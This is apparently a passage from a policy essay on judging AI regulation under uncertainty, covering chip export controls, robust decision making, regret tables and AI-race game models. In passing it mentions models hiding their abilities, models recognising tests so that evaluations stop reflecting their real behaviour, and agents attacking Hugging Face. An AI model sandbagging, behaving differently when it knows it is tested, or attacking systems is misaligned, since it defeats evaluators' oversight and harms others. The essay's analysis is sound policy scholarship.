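The fall in new apps is better evidence because it also happened in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. However, the decline began before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have anticipated the law, but Apple had also started rejecting apps made from commercial templates in 2017. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

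The GDPR probably did reduce the supply of apps, but the estimate that it drove out a third of them is likely too high. Users' losses are also hard to measure. The apps that left had a combined market share of about 3 per cent, but Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Most of that estimated loss comes from apps that developers never launched, and it assumes these would have been as popular on average as the ones they did launch. The estimate also leaves out the value of better privacy. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, although part of this fall continued an earlier trend.

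### American chips and Chinese models

American export controls are closer to the example rule because they target the computing power behind frontier AI. People still disagree about whether they have worked. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* argues that they backfired. It points out that the best Chinese models perform almost as well as American ones, and that losing access to chips made Chinese developers train models more efficiently and gave the Chinese government a reason to spend more on domestic chipmakers.

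This compares the result with the policy's goal, but measuring the controls' effect requires comparing it with how good Chinese models would have been without them. A developer six months behind might otherwise have been three months behind, or ahead. China was also investing heavily before the controls began. Its national chip fund raised $22 billion in 2014, four years before the first restrictions that Defence24 discusses.

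People who argue that US export controls on chips have failed usually cite DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that impressed many people in early 2025. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. R1's success is therefore partly evidence that the original limits were badly chosen. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money.

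Chinese companies also found other ways around the rules. According to an Institute for Progress estimate in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. A simple forecast would leave out these kinds of response, which together account for more than two-fifths of the estimated supply.

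The United States tried to close one of these gaps on 16 November 2026 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Data centres now need an American licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese customers. Tencent's president has said that training of the company's models will slow down. Chinese developers have recently been about six months behind American ones, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to as much as nine months.

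If it does, the new rule will not be the only possible cause, because American developers have also cracked down on distillation, which means training a model to imitate a more capable model's answers. The controls will also affect competition within China. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiled Nvidia chips and have other income, while smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI must keep releasing new models to raise money.

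Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) uses a more suitable counterfactual than Defence24 does, because it compares two possible American policies, one that lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers and one that enforces strict controls. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under each policy.

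| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Rent out computing power | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

These figures come from scenarios, not measurements, but they illustrate the Lucas critique well. If American policy has no effect on Chinese chip production, strict controls widen the 2030 gap from 5 to 17 times when production grows slowly, or from 3 to 5 times when it grows quickly. But if production grows quickly only because of strict controls, the gap is 5 times under either policy. Strict controls would still have a temporary benefit, because the gap in 2027 would be 12 times instead of 7.

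It is therefore important to know how much the controls speed up Chinese production. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told the news agency AFP that one outcome could be faster adoption of domestic chips. The analysts in Tao's article in the state-run Global Times gave some of the credit to demand for affordable AI services, which would exist without the controls. China has also effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that the United States had approved for sale. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, but they still have serious manufacturing problems. When the Chinese company CXMT began making an advanced type of memory for AI chips, only a fifth of its output was usable.

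Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, since computing power is valuable and they have gone to great trouble to get it. Nobody has convincingly measured the slowdown.

### The case for restraint

Economists still disagree about the effects of a privacy law that took effect more than eight years ago, so a government has reason to doubt its forecast of what an AI rule will do. Some people go further and say the necessary knowledge cannot be collected.

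The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this argument. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that the most useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people and is often specific to one place and time. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, although almost none of them know why. No central planner could tell each of them how much tin to save. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he added that when many variables interact, science can often predict only general patterns. For instance, the theory of evolution explains how species arise but can't predict which species will exist in a million years.

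Applied to AI, Hayek's argument would be roughly that millions of people are discovering what AI models do well and badly, and much of what they learn never reaches a report that a regulator could read. A rule that blocks a release also blocks the discoveries people would have made with the model. If one company makes a mistake, its rivals can try something different and customers can see which works better, but a regulator's mistake binds every company, so nobody is allowed to show that another approach would have been better. *Complex and Entangled Public Policy* adds that a policy's designer can become entangled in the system being regulated, so the policy may work less well in practice than it appears to in a model.

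Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic* (2024) that current European and American AI rules deal only with risks already identified. She calls for "regulatory humility", meaning that governments should admit that such rules cannot guarantee safety. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they don't. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, and prefers rules for particular uses and insurance to compensate victims.

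Potts (2025) argues in *Governing Hyperobjects* that to regulate a system, a government has to stand outside it and have a model of how it works. A central bank, for example, observes inflation, compares it with a target and changes interest rates. Potts thinks AI is a "hyperobject", the philosopher Timothy Morton's term for things such as global warming that are too large and spread out for anyone to see whole. According to Potts, nobody is outside AI, and the only reliable way to learn what it will do is to let it run. He concludes that people can govern it only from within, through shared rules that communities build into software and keep adjusting.

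Potts's central bank example counts against his argument. A central bank is part of the economy, and its economic models are often wrong, but it can still influence inflation. He also accepts that a government can regulate an individual AI model, which is all the example rule is meant to do. Rules that communities write into their software would not stop a developer who refused to join.

Howell is right that a rule can't list every harm in advance, but insurers can't foresee every harm either. They have to set premiums without any record of claims for disasters that have never happened. When private insurers would not cover the full risk of nuclear accidents, Congress passed a law in 1957 that limited the industry's liability and made the government pay part of the damages.

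Hayek's argument is harder to answer, but it supports some rules better than others. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted some regulation, such as requiring special precautions with poisonous substances. Prices also reflect harm to strangers only if somebody has to pay for it. His reasoning is most persuasive when many people try different things and can learn from one another's mistakes. That describes AI users much better than the few companies that develop frontier models, where a single mistake could affect thousands of products at once.

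The effects of not regulating are just as hard for a government to predict as those of a new rule, because developers would still adapt to rivals, lawsuits and attackers. Complexity alone therefore cannot justify a presumption against regulation. Supporters of restraint must also argue that a regulator's mistakes are usually larger or harder to correct than a developer's. That may be true of a licensing system, but it is doubtful for a reporting duty that expires after three years.

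### Resilience instead of restriction

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer an alternative that does not depend on leaving things alone. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm. It limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

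By this standard, if a legislature passes the example rule, it has the first two marks but not the third. The Commerce Department's June 2026 decision to make Anthropic suspend its newest models probably had all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI models would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. The main techniques for building AI are public, and models with downloadable weights are only months behind the best ones, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Keeping dangerous abilities from spreading could therefore require licences for new models, limits on publishing weights, and perhaps controls on research. They recall that in the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed most of those limits, and encryption now protects online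 banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. After early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people made software easier to repair and paid researchers to report flaws. Freely available automated tools that found flaws faster than any human became important to defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, which is an advantage when nobody can establish how much of the harm AI caused.

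Resilience still needs a government that can act. Kapoor and Narayanan list legislation, funding, warning systems and cooperation between agencies as requirements, and they admit that the American government is not known for being good at these. That record may be a reason to improve the government, as they hope, but a government choosing a policy this year has to work with the institutions it has.

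Resilience measures also need causal accounts. Screening DNA orders prevents an attack only if the attacker buys from a company that screens, cannot split the order among several suppliers, and cannot make the DNA at home. The example rule is vulnerable to the same kinds of evasion. A compulsory screening law would also have two of the three marks of an extraordinary intervention, because it would take effect before the disaster and burden companies that had done nothing wrong. The marks help show how much justification a measure needs, but they do not distinguish resilience measures from restrictions.

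Some harms also leave too little time to recover. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup after an attack, although patients may suffer in the meantime. But when Covid-19 spread, scientists developed the first vaccines in less than a year, far faster than any earlier vaccine, and the disease had still killed at least 1.8 million people by the end of 2020.

A short delay can be valuable in such cases. Suppose defenders need nine months to prepare after seeing a new ability, and attackers get a model with that ability after six. People are then exposed for three months, and a rule that delayed the attackers by that long would close the gap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well. But if defenders need five years, as they might to replace old equipment in power stations, a three-month delay makes little difference.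 The government would have to start strengthening those defences long before anyone built the model.

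## Comparing policies without relying on one forecast

A government that can't forecast how developers will respond to a rule can still work out how the rule would perform under many different responses. Analysts more often combine the evidence into a best estimate of the future and then choose the policy that suits it, an approach that Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call "predict-then-act" in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. They think it works well when the forecast is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, as the two camps in the AI debate do over the probability of a catastrophe, or they may trust the forecast too much and choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently.

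### Robust decision making

RAND, an American research organization, developed an alternative called robust decision making. Analysts use it to find policies that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if they are best in none. They start with a policy and search for the futures in which it would fail.

1. They list the possible policies, the goals, and the facts that nobody knows. For the example rule, the unknown facts might include how often tests detect a danger and how easily attackers can switch to another model.
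2. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of those facts.
3. The analysts score every policy in every future.
4. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
5. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and score it again.

Southern California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier, used this method on a long-range plan from 2005 that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency met its own targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, exceeded the original estimate by at least 20 per cent. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. The high costs came from a combination of three conditions: at least 10 per cent less rain, at least a 3 per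 cent drop in the rain that soaked into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than the agency had expected.

The agency then considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether the gap between supply and demand exceeded a set limit, and acting if it did. This change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which brought the failures down to 25.

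A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't have a 60 per cent chance of failing, because nobody claims that the futures are equally likely. The useful result is the list of three conditions, which people could discuss even if they disagreed about climate change.

The method can also expose an assumption that decides the answer. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a programme that covers part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 per cent of the losses, along with 16 other unknowns, and found that renewal saved taxpayers money at almost any payment above zero. Congress renewed the programme. Lempert and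 colleagues say their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but they were judging their own work, and insurers had also been lobbying for renewal.

Both problems were easier than frontier AI. Hydrologists have good models of how rain reaches a well, and the water agency could say exactly what it meant by failure, as aviation regulators can. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that American rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of ability that require extra safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how likely or severe a harm may be. The government would have to decide how much harm counts as failure before anyone could test the example rule in a thousand futures.

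### A regret table for the example rule

A small version of the method can be done with just a table. Suppose a government is choosing between no rule, a strict rule, and a staged rule. The strict rule makes developers test their models and withhold any that fail. The staged rule requires only testing now, but lets officials later require developers to withhold models that fail. The government considers three futures, in which AI progresses slowly, progresses fast with some warning before the worst dangers appear, or progresses fast without warning.

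Each policy gets a made-up score in each future. The number in brackets is the regret, meaning how far the score falls short of the best policy's score in that future.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress with warning | Fast progress without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 (0) | −20 (24) | −40 (35) | 35 |
| **Strict rule** | **2 (8)** | **4 (0)** | **−5 (0)** | **8** |
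| Staged rule | 8 (2) | 3 (1) | −25 (20) | 20 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should choose the strict rule. But if it is sure it will get a warning, it can ignore the last future. The largest regrets are then 24 for no rule, 8 for the strict rule and 2 for the staged rule, so it should choose the staged rule.

The choice therefore depends on whether the government can expect a warning. If the other two futures are equally likely, the staged rule has the higher average score as long as the chance of fast progress without warning is below about 11 per cent. Above that, the strict rule is the better choice. Officials only need to judge whether the chance is above or below this threshold, which is easier than estimating it exactly. The evidence on sudden abilities helps somewhat, since researchers have predicted some jumps, but only a short way ahead.

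The table also shows where to improve the staged rule. It does badly only when there is no warning, because officials act too late. Suppose that giving them an emergency power to stop a release lowers the rule's score by 1 point in each of the first two columns but raises its score without warning from −25 to −12. The staged rule then scores 7, 2 and −12, and its largest regret is 7, slightly less than the strict rule's.

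When a government compares policies by their largest regret, adding a policy nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the original table also included a large subsidy for developers, which scores 25 with slow progress, −60 with fast progress and a warning, and −90 with fast progress and no warning. Its largest regret is 85, so the government rejects it. But its high score under slow progress raises the strict rule's largest regret from 8 to 23, while the staged rule's stays at 20. The staged rule now wins, although neither rule's scores have changed. A government should therefore check whether its choice changes when it adds or removes options.

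### Policy pathways

In the regret table, the government decides only once. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined earlier methods into one for planning a sequence of decisions. Its central idea is the adaptation tipping point, the condition at which a policy stops meeting its goals. A dyke that can cope with half a metre of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at half a metre, whether that happens in 2050 or 2090. Engineers can often work out this condition even when nobody can predict when it will be reached.

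Planners then draw the possible routes from one policy to the next, often as a metro map where some lines connect and others end. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, add signals for when to start the next policy or reconsider the plan.

The example rule would reach a tipping point when models can reliably recognize a test, because test results would then be poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The government could then switch to inspecting developers' records or strengthening the defences of likely targets. The line on the map for blocking the publication of a model's weights ends early, because the government can no longer use that option once the developer has published them.

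A signal has to come well before the tipping point, since a new policy takes time to set up. Suppose developers' own tests stop being good enough once models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months. If the government needs a year to build its own testing centre, it has to start three doublings earlier, at 12.5 hours. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from just below 12.5 hours to far above 100, so officials who relied on this signal could not have told whether the time to start had already passed.

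### System maps and simulated people

All of these methods need a way to link a policy to its results. The simplest is a system map, a diagram in which arrows join causes to effects. An arrow gets a plus sign if increasing the cause increases the effect, and a minus sign if it reduces the effect.

Suppose more testing leads to fewer incidents (minus), more incidents lead to more political pressure (plus), more pressure leads to stricter enforcement (plus), and stricter enforcement leads to more testing (plus). A loop with an odd number of minus signs counteracts a change. If developers cut their testing, incidents rise and enforcement eventually pushes testing back up. But when one developer rushes, its rival rushes more too, which makes the first rush even more. That loop has no minus signs, so it amplifies a change. People can use a map of these links to notice both loops, but not to work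 out which is stronger.

An agent-based model can help compare policies, but it requires more assumptions. Programmers create simulated people or companies, give each one rules of behaviour, and let them interact. In the best-known early example, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups of people on a grid and let anyone move who had too few neighbours from their own group. Separate neighbourhoods usually formed even when everyone would have been content in a mixed one, a result that nobody could have found by studying one person's preferences.

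### A model of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known model of this kind for AI regulation. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful rivals instead of calculating the best strategy.

In the basic version, two developers race through *W* rounds towards a prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it needs only *W* ÷ *s* rounds, but it runs a risk *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. The developers also share a small benefit *b* in each round, and an unsafe developer who gets caught loses its share for that round.

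Each of 100 developers follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. From time to time a developer compares itself with another and copies that developer's strategy with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (rival's payoff − own payoff)))

In the main examples β is 0.1, so a developer whose rival earns 10 more copies it 73 per cent of the time.

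When the race is short, the prize matters far more than anything else, so the table leaves out the small benefits and costs. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and unsafe developers who move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two safe developers share 100 a round, so each gets 50. Two unsafe developers finish sooner and would each get 75 a round, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster. An unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round before allowing for disaster, and the safe one gets almost nothing.

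| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe developers gets | Each of two unsafe developers gets | An unsafe developer gets against a safe one | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| **60 per cent** | **50** | **30** | **60** | **Unsafe** |
| 90 per cent | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

In this model, regulation helps when the risk is 60 per cent, because developers would all be better off if everyone were safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads anyway. At 90 per cent, developers choose safety without a rule, so a rule changes nothing. At 20 per cent, they gain more from an unsafe race than from a safe one, so in the model a rule that forced them to be safe would do harm.

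With the same payoffs, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent here. The safe strategy spreads when its total payoff against one safe and one unsafe opponent is higher than the unsafe strategy's, which requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent. Regulation therefore helps when *p* is between 33 and 78 per cent. This range grows with more developers in the race, because at least one of them is more likely to be unsafe.

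In a very long race, the prize is so distant that income from each round and the chance of getting caught matter more, so most developers behave safely. Han and colleagues find that in some cases developers are too cautious, and that less monitoring would increase their average payoff.

These percentages come from illustrative numbers, so they aren't estimates of real risks. A more serious limitation is that the average payoff counts only the developers. One variant includes harm to other developers in the race, but still leaves out the public. Suppose each disaster also causes outsiders a loss of 5,000, half the value of the prize. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe developers together earn 120 a round and cause 0.4 disasters on average. Outsiders then lose an expected 2,000, or 30 a round over a race of about 67 rounds. This makes the unsafe race worth 90 a round to society, compared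 with 100 for the safe race, so requiring safety would help after all.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, offers a reason why leaving out the public might be acceptable. It argues that many of the most severe AI risks may fall first on developers and their immediate users, which makes the AI race unlike a nuclear arms race. That may be true of some risks, but Hugging Face was attacked by agents it had not built.

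### Later versions of the model

In a 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments, Han and three co-authors modeled a race in which developers could sign binding promises to be safe, with penalties only for those who broke them. In a short race, this gave good results at every level of risk, because developers could still take risks openly when the risks were low.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues added users and regulators in *Trust AI regulation?* (2024). Their regulators also follow their own interests, and some save money by not enforcing the rules. Enforcement improved when users' trust in AI depended on regulators doing their job, provided enforcement was not too expensive. This corrects the example rule's causal chain, which assumes that regulators are willing to enforce the rule.

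Another successor, *Both eyes open*, examines how to pay private auditors like those in the Illinois law. If auditors earn money only when they catch a violation, developers learn to adjust their behaviour to the auditors' effort, and the auditors have little reason to invent better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend paying auditors unless they miss a violation they should have found.

More recent models include more players. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) examines whether news coverage could partly replace a regulator. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) studies rewards and punishments among regulators, companies and users, who all change their strategies over time. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trusting an AI system as monitoring it less, and warns that companies may shift more and more risk onto their users.

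*The Two Genie Game* (2026) models regulation through audits. A computer program has checked its proofs, though some still rely on assumptions stated in advance. This check removes doubts about the algebra, but it can't establish that real developers behave like the ones in the model, which is the larger doubt about all of this research. None of these models produces a number that a government could put in a law, but they are useful for showing that an apparently helpful incentive can fail.

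### When a policy changes the economy

Jean-François Mercure, Simon Sharpe and colleagues raised a different objection to standard cost-benefit analysis in a 2021 paper in *Global Environmental Change*. They argued that it suits small changes to an economy whose structure stays the same. A policy that creates new industries also changes the prices and technologies that analysts used to judge it.

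Risk-opportunity analysis is a proposed way to compare policies without relying on one forecast. Analysts ask how a policy would affect the processes that drive change, such as learning and investment, and whether it would strengthen or weaken the feedback loops among them. They then describe the risks and opportunities, including unlikely but extreme ones, without adding them up into one sum of money, so decision-makers have to weigh them.

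Solar power is the standard example. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, when panels were a very expensive way to cut emissions. The payments enlarged the market, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply, and lower prices enlarged the market again. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent. An analysis that assumed panel prices would stay at their 2000 level would have counted the cost of the subsidies but missed most of the benefit.

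The example rule could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a thorough test costs $10 million today and each doubling of experience cuts the cost by 20 per cent, it would cost about $3.3 million after five doublings. Small developers might then afford tests that only large ones can afford now. But the rule could instead create a few powerful testing companies that resist better methods. In a risk-opportunity analysis, analysts would describe both possibilities and look for early signs of each.

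This is a better way to think about rules that could reshape the AI industry, but it is easier to abuse because supporters of almost any subsidy can claim it will create a future opportunity. The British and French governments expected a large market for Concorde, their supersonic airliner, but only 14 ever carried paying passengers. Solar power is a well-chosen example of success, but nobody has shown that analysts using this method could have predicted that it would succeed and Concorde would not.

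### Attempts to use these methods for frontier AI

Ziosi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the suitability of robust decision making for frontier AI was still "largely untested". They also thought cost-benefit analysis was a poor fit for frontier AI because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. Several teams have completed related work, but none of it fully tests a frontier AI rule.

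The most ambitious is by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, which deals with harms from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against political manipulation, such as making publishers disclose their use of AI. That allows 2^31, or more than 2 billion, combinations. The researchers searched them with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and alters the better solutions. It rated each combination by

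α × reduction in harm − β × cost + γ × public support

where the three weights are up to the user. With equal weights, the program chose a few cheap and popular measures. When the reduction in harm counted most, it chose many different ones.

The program's weak point is its estimate of the reduction in harm. A language model rewrote short stories about AI harms as if the measures were in force, and a second model, matched to ratings from the public, rated how severe and widespread the harm now seemed. Barnett and colleagues say that this measures perceived harm and is only a way to find promising options. The causal account comes from the language model, which writes a story in which the policy works, so a measure that companies would easily evade could still get a high score if the story left out the evasion.

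RAND researchers have also tried exercises and game theory. For *Infinite Potential* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Such an exercise can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, which a simulation would miss unless a programmer had thought of it. But it explores one future in depth, so it can't be used to compare policies across many. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the international race to build human-level AI as a series of mathematical games, to find each side's most likely actions and possible routes to cooperation.

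*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that companies and governments prepare for the failure of preventive measures. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan saying what they would do in each one. Some might put up money that they would lose if they didn't act. The filings would also help modellers, who otherwise have to guess how each company would respond. But the plans might not be honest, since a developer has little reason to tell a regulator that it would release a dangerous model to keep up with a rival.

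Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes simulating AI rules before adopting them, using methods from a study of why engineering students drop out. In that study, a student who failed one required course could fall behind in every course that depended on it. Paz argues that AI regulation has the same structure, because companies, like students, adapt to rules, and early events limit later choices in both settings. The methods may well transfer to AI, but the findings are much less likely to, because companies, unlike students, can lobby to rewrite the rules or move their operations to another country.

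Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and keep as many options open as possible. This is a robust policy in spirit, but they argue for it without testing it in simulated futures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to use forecasts to build a range of scenarios. It suggests watching for specific events that should change the plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

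### Choosing the futures and stating a reason

Modellers' choice of futures can influence the result. Deleting one column from the regret table changed the winner, and the water agency's original plan looked sound because nobody had tested it against a changing climate. A government can reduce this problem by letting opponents of a rule add their own futures, although any that nobody has imagined will still be missing. Developers might add a future in which testing delays a valuable medicine, and safety researchers one in which a model hides its abilities. If the rule does well in both, neither side can easily blame the choice of futures.

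Untested models can also mislead. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) answers this objection with a distinction drawn by Steve Bankes, one of the researchers behind robust decision making. In consolidative modelling, analysts build a single model and use it as a substitute for the real system, so it has to be accurate. In exploratory modelling, they run many plausible models to learn how the conclusions change with the assumptions, so no single run has to be right.

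Comparing policies across many simulated futures works well when the runs differ in the ways that matter. If all of a thousand runs assume that developers never evade a rule, their agreement is no evidence that the rule would work if developers did evade it. Analysts should therefore use models with different structures and test them on past events. For example, they could start a model of chip controls in October 2022 and see whether any simulated company redesigns its chips to fall just below the limit, as Nvidia did. If none ever does, the model is a poor guide to how developers would respond to compute thresholds.

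Officials may also ignore the results. *WhatIf* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring simulations as a group, notes that earlier tools often went unused because they didn't match how experts reason. When results are reduced to a simple message, people can also forget the conditions attached to them. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it, a scenario the team called unlikely. Many people later treated the figure as a failed forecast. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, thinks that relying on predictions can itself undermine trust in experts, and recommends that experts work through several models with the public.

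A minister or judge still needs a reason that someone can put into words. "The rule did well in 9,000 of 10,000 simulated futures" is a bad reason, because the modellers chose which futures to simulate. Under *State Farm*, an American agency would have to connect its choice to the facts it found, and it could not do so by citing the simulation's results. But searching for the conditions in which a policy fails produces reasons that are easy to state. An agency that chose the staged rule could explain that the rule does badly only if AI progresses fast and gives no warning, and cite its evidence that this is unlikely. Opponents could then challenge that evidence without having to understand the simulation.

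## Simple rules and tools that need less causal knowledge

Simulating a thousand futures takes data and staff that a regulator may not have. Some people think regulators of complex systems should not try, because a crude rule will often work better than a refined one.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), who both worked at the Bank of England, made the best-known case for this view in *The dog and the frisbee*. A physicist working out where a frisbee would land would have to allow for wind and spin, but a dog catches it by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros thought bank regulators had been behaving too much like the physicist.

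### Two ways to measure a bank's safety

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The simplest measure of safety is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. A risk-weighted ratio also divides capital by assets, but gives safer assets less weight. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital, $80 billion of mortgages with a weight of 50 per cent and $20 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero. Its leverage ratio is 4 ÷ 100, or 4 per cent, and its risk-weighted ratio is 4 ÷ 40, or 10 per cent.

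The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long and used five risk weights. Later versions let banks calculate the weights with their own models. By 2010 the agreement was 616 pages long, and a large bank might have to make several million calculations.

Haldane and Madouros compared the two ratios for about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, these 37 banks had risk-weighted ratios that did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

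One explanation is overfitting. A formula with many adjustable numbers can fit past data well but predict badly, because it matches accidents in the data along with the lasting patterns. Banks often estimated their credit models from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one cycle of boom and crisis. Haldane and Madouros also simulated an asset whose price followed a known formula. Forecasters who used the correct formula but had to estimate its numbers from past prices needed about 400 years of daily data to outperform those who used a simpler, incorrect formula.

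An AI regulator has far less data than a bank. If it scored models on 20 weighted indicators but had records of only 15, it could almost always find weights that matched the records perfectly, even if the indicators were random numbers.

But among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not a significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the risks of small banks may be easier to estimate. Another possible explanation is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, and could do so while buying riskier assets. If so, the leverage ratio may have predicted failure well among large global banks partly because many of them were not yet trying to meet it.

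The original 1988 agreement had a similar weakness. Its few broad weights encouraged banks to move risk into categories with low weights, according to a 2013 speech published by the BIS, an organization of central banks. Haldane and Madouros therefore wanted regulators to give the two ratios more equal importance and to stop relying on banks' own models. Their evidence is good support for adding a simple measure, but weaker support for using only that measure.

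### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated an apparently opposite principle in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces.

Suppose a regulator faces nine kinds of incident and has three possible responses. Suppose also that any given response leads to a different outcome for each kind of incident. The regulator can then reduce the number of outcomes to 9 ÷ 3 = 3 at best. If only one outcome is acceptable, it will sometimes fail, however well it chooses.

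The law is weaker when one response works against several disturbances. If each response gives the same outcome for *k* kinds of incident, the minimum becomes

number of disturbances ÷ (*k* × number of responses)

With *k* equal to 3, this is 9 ÷ (3 × 3) = 1, so three responses may be enough. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who must parry each thrust differently, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it from many kinds of blow. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, moving more or moving less.

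Bank capital absorbs losses whether the cause is bad mortgages or fraud, which helps explain why such a simple measure can work. Backups in a hospital also help against many kinds of attack. Tests for dangerous capabilities are more specific, since a test for hacking doesn't detect dangerous capabilities involving pathogens.

The two principles conflict less than they seem to, because overfitting is a problem in measuring danger and Ashby's law is about responding to danger. A law can use one crude number to decide which models officials should examine, then give those officials many possible responses. Haldane and Madouros wanted a similar approach for banks, with a shorter rulebook and fewer but more experienced supervisors who could use their judgement.

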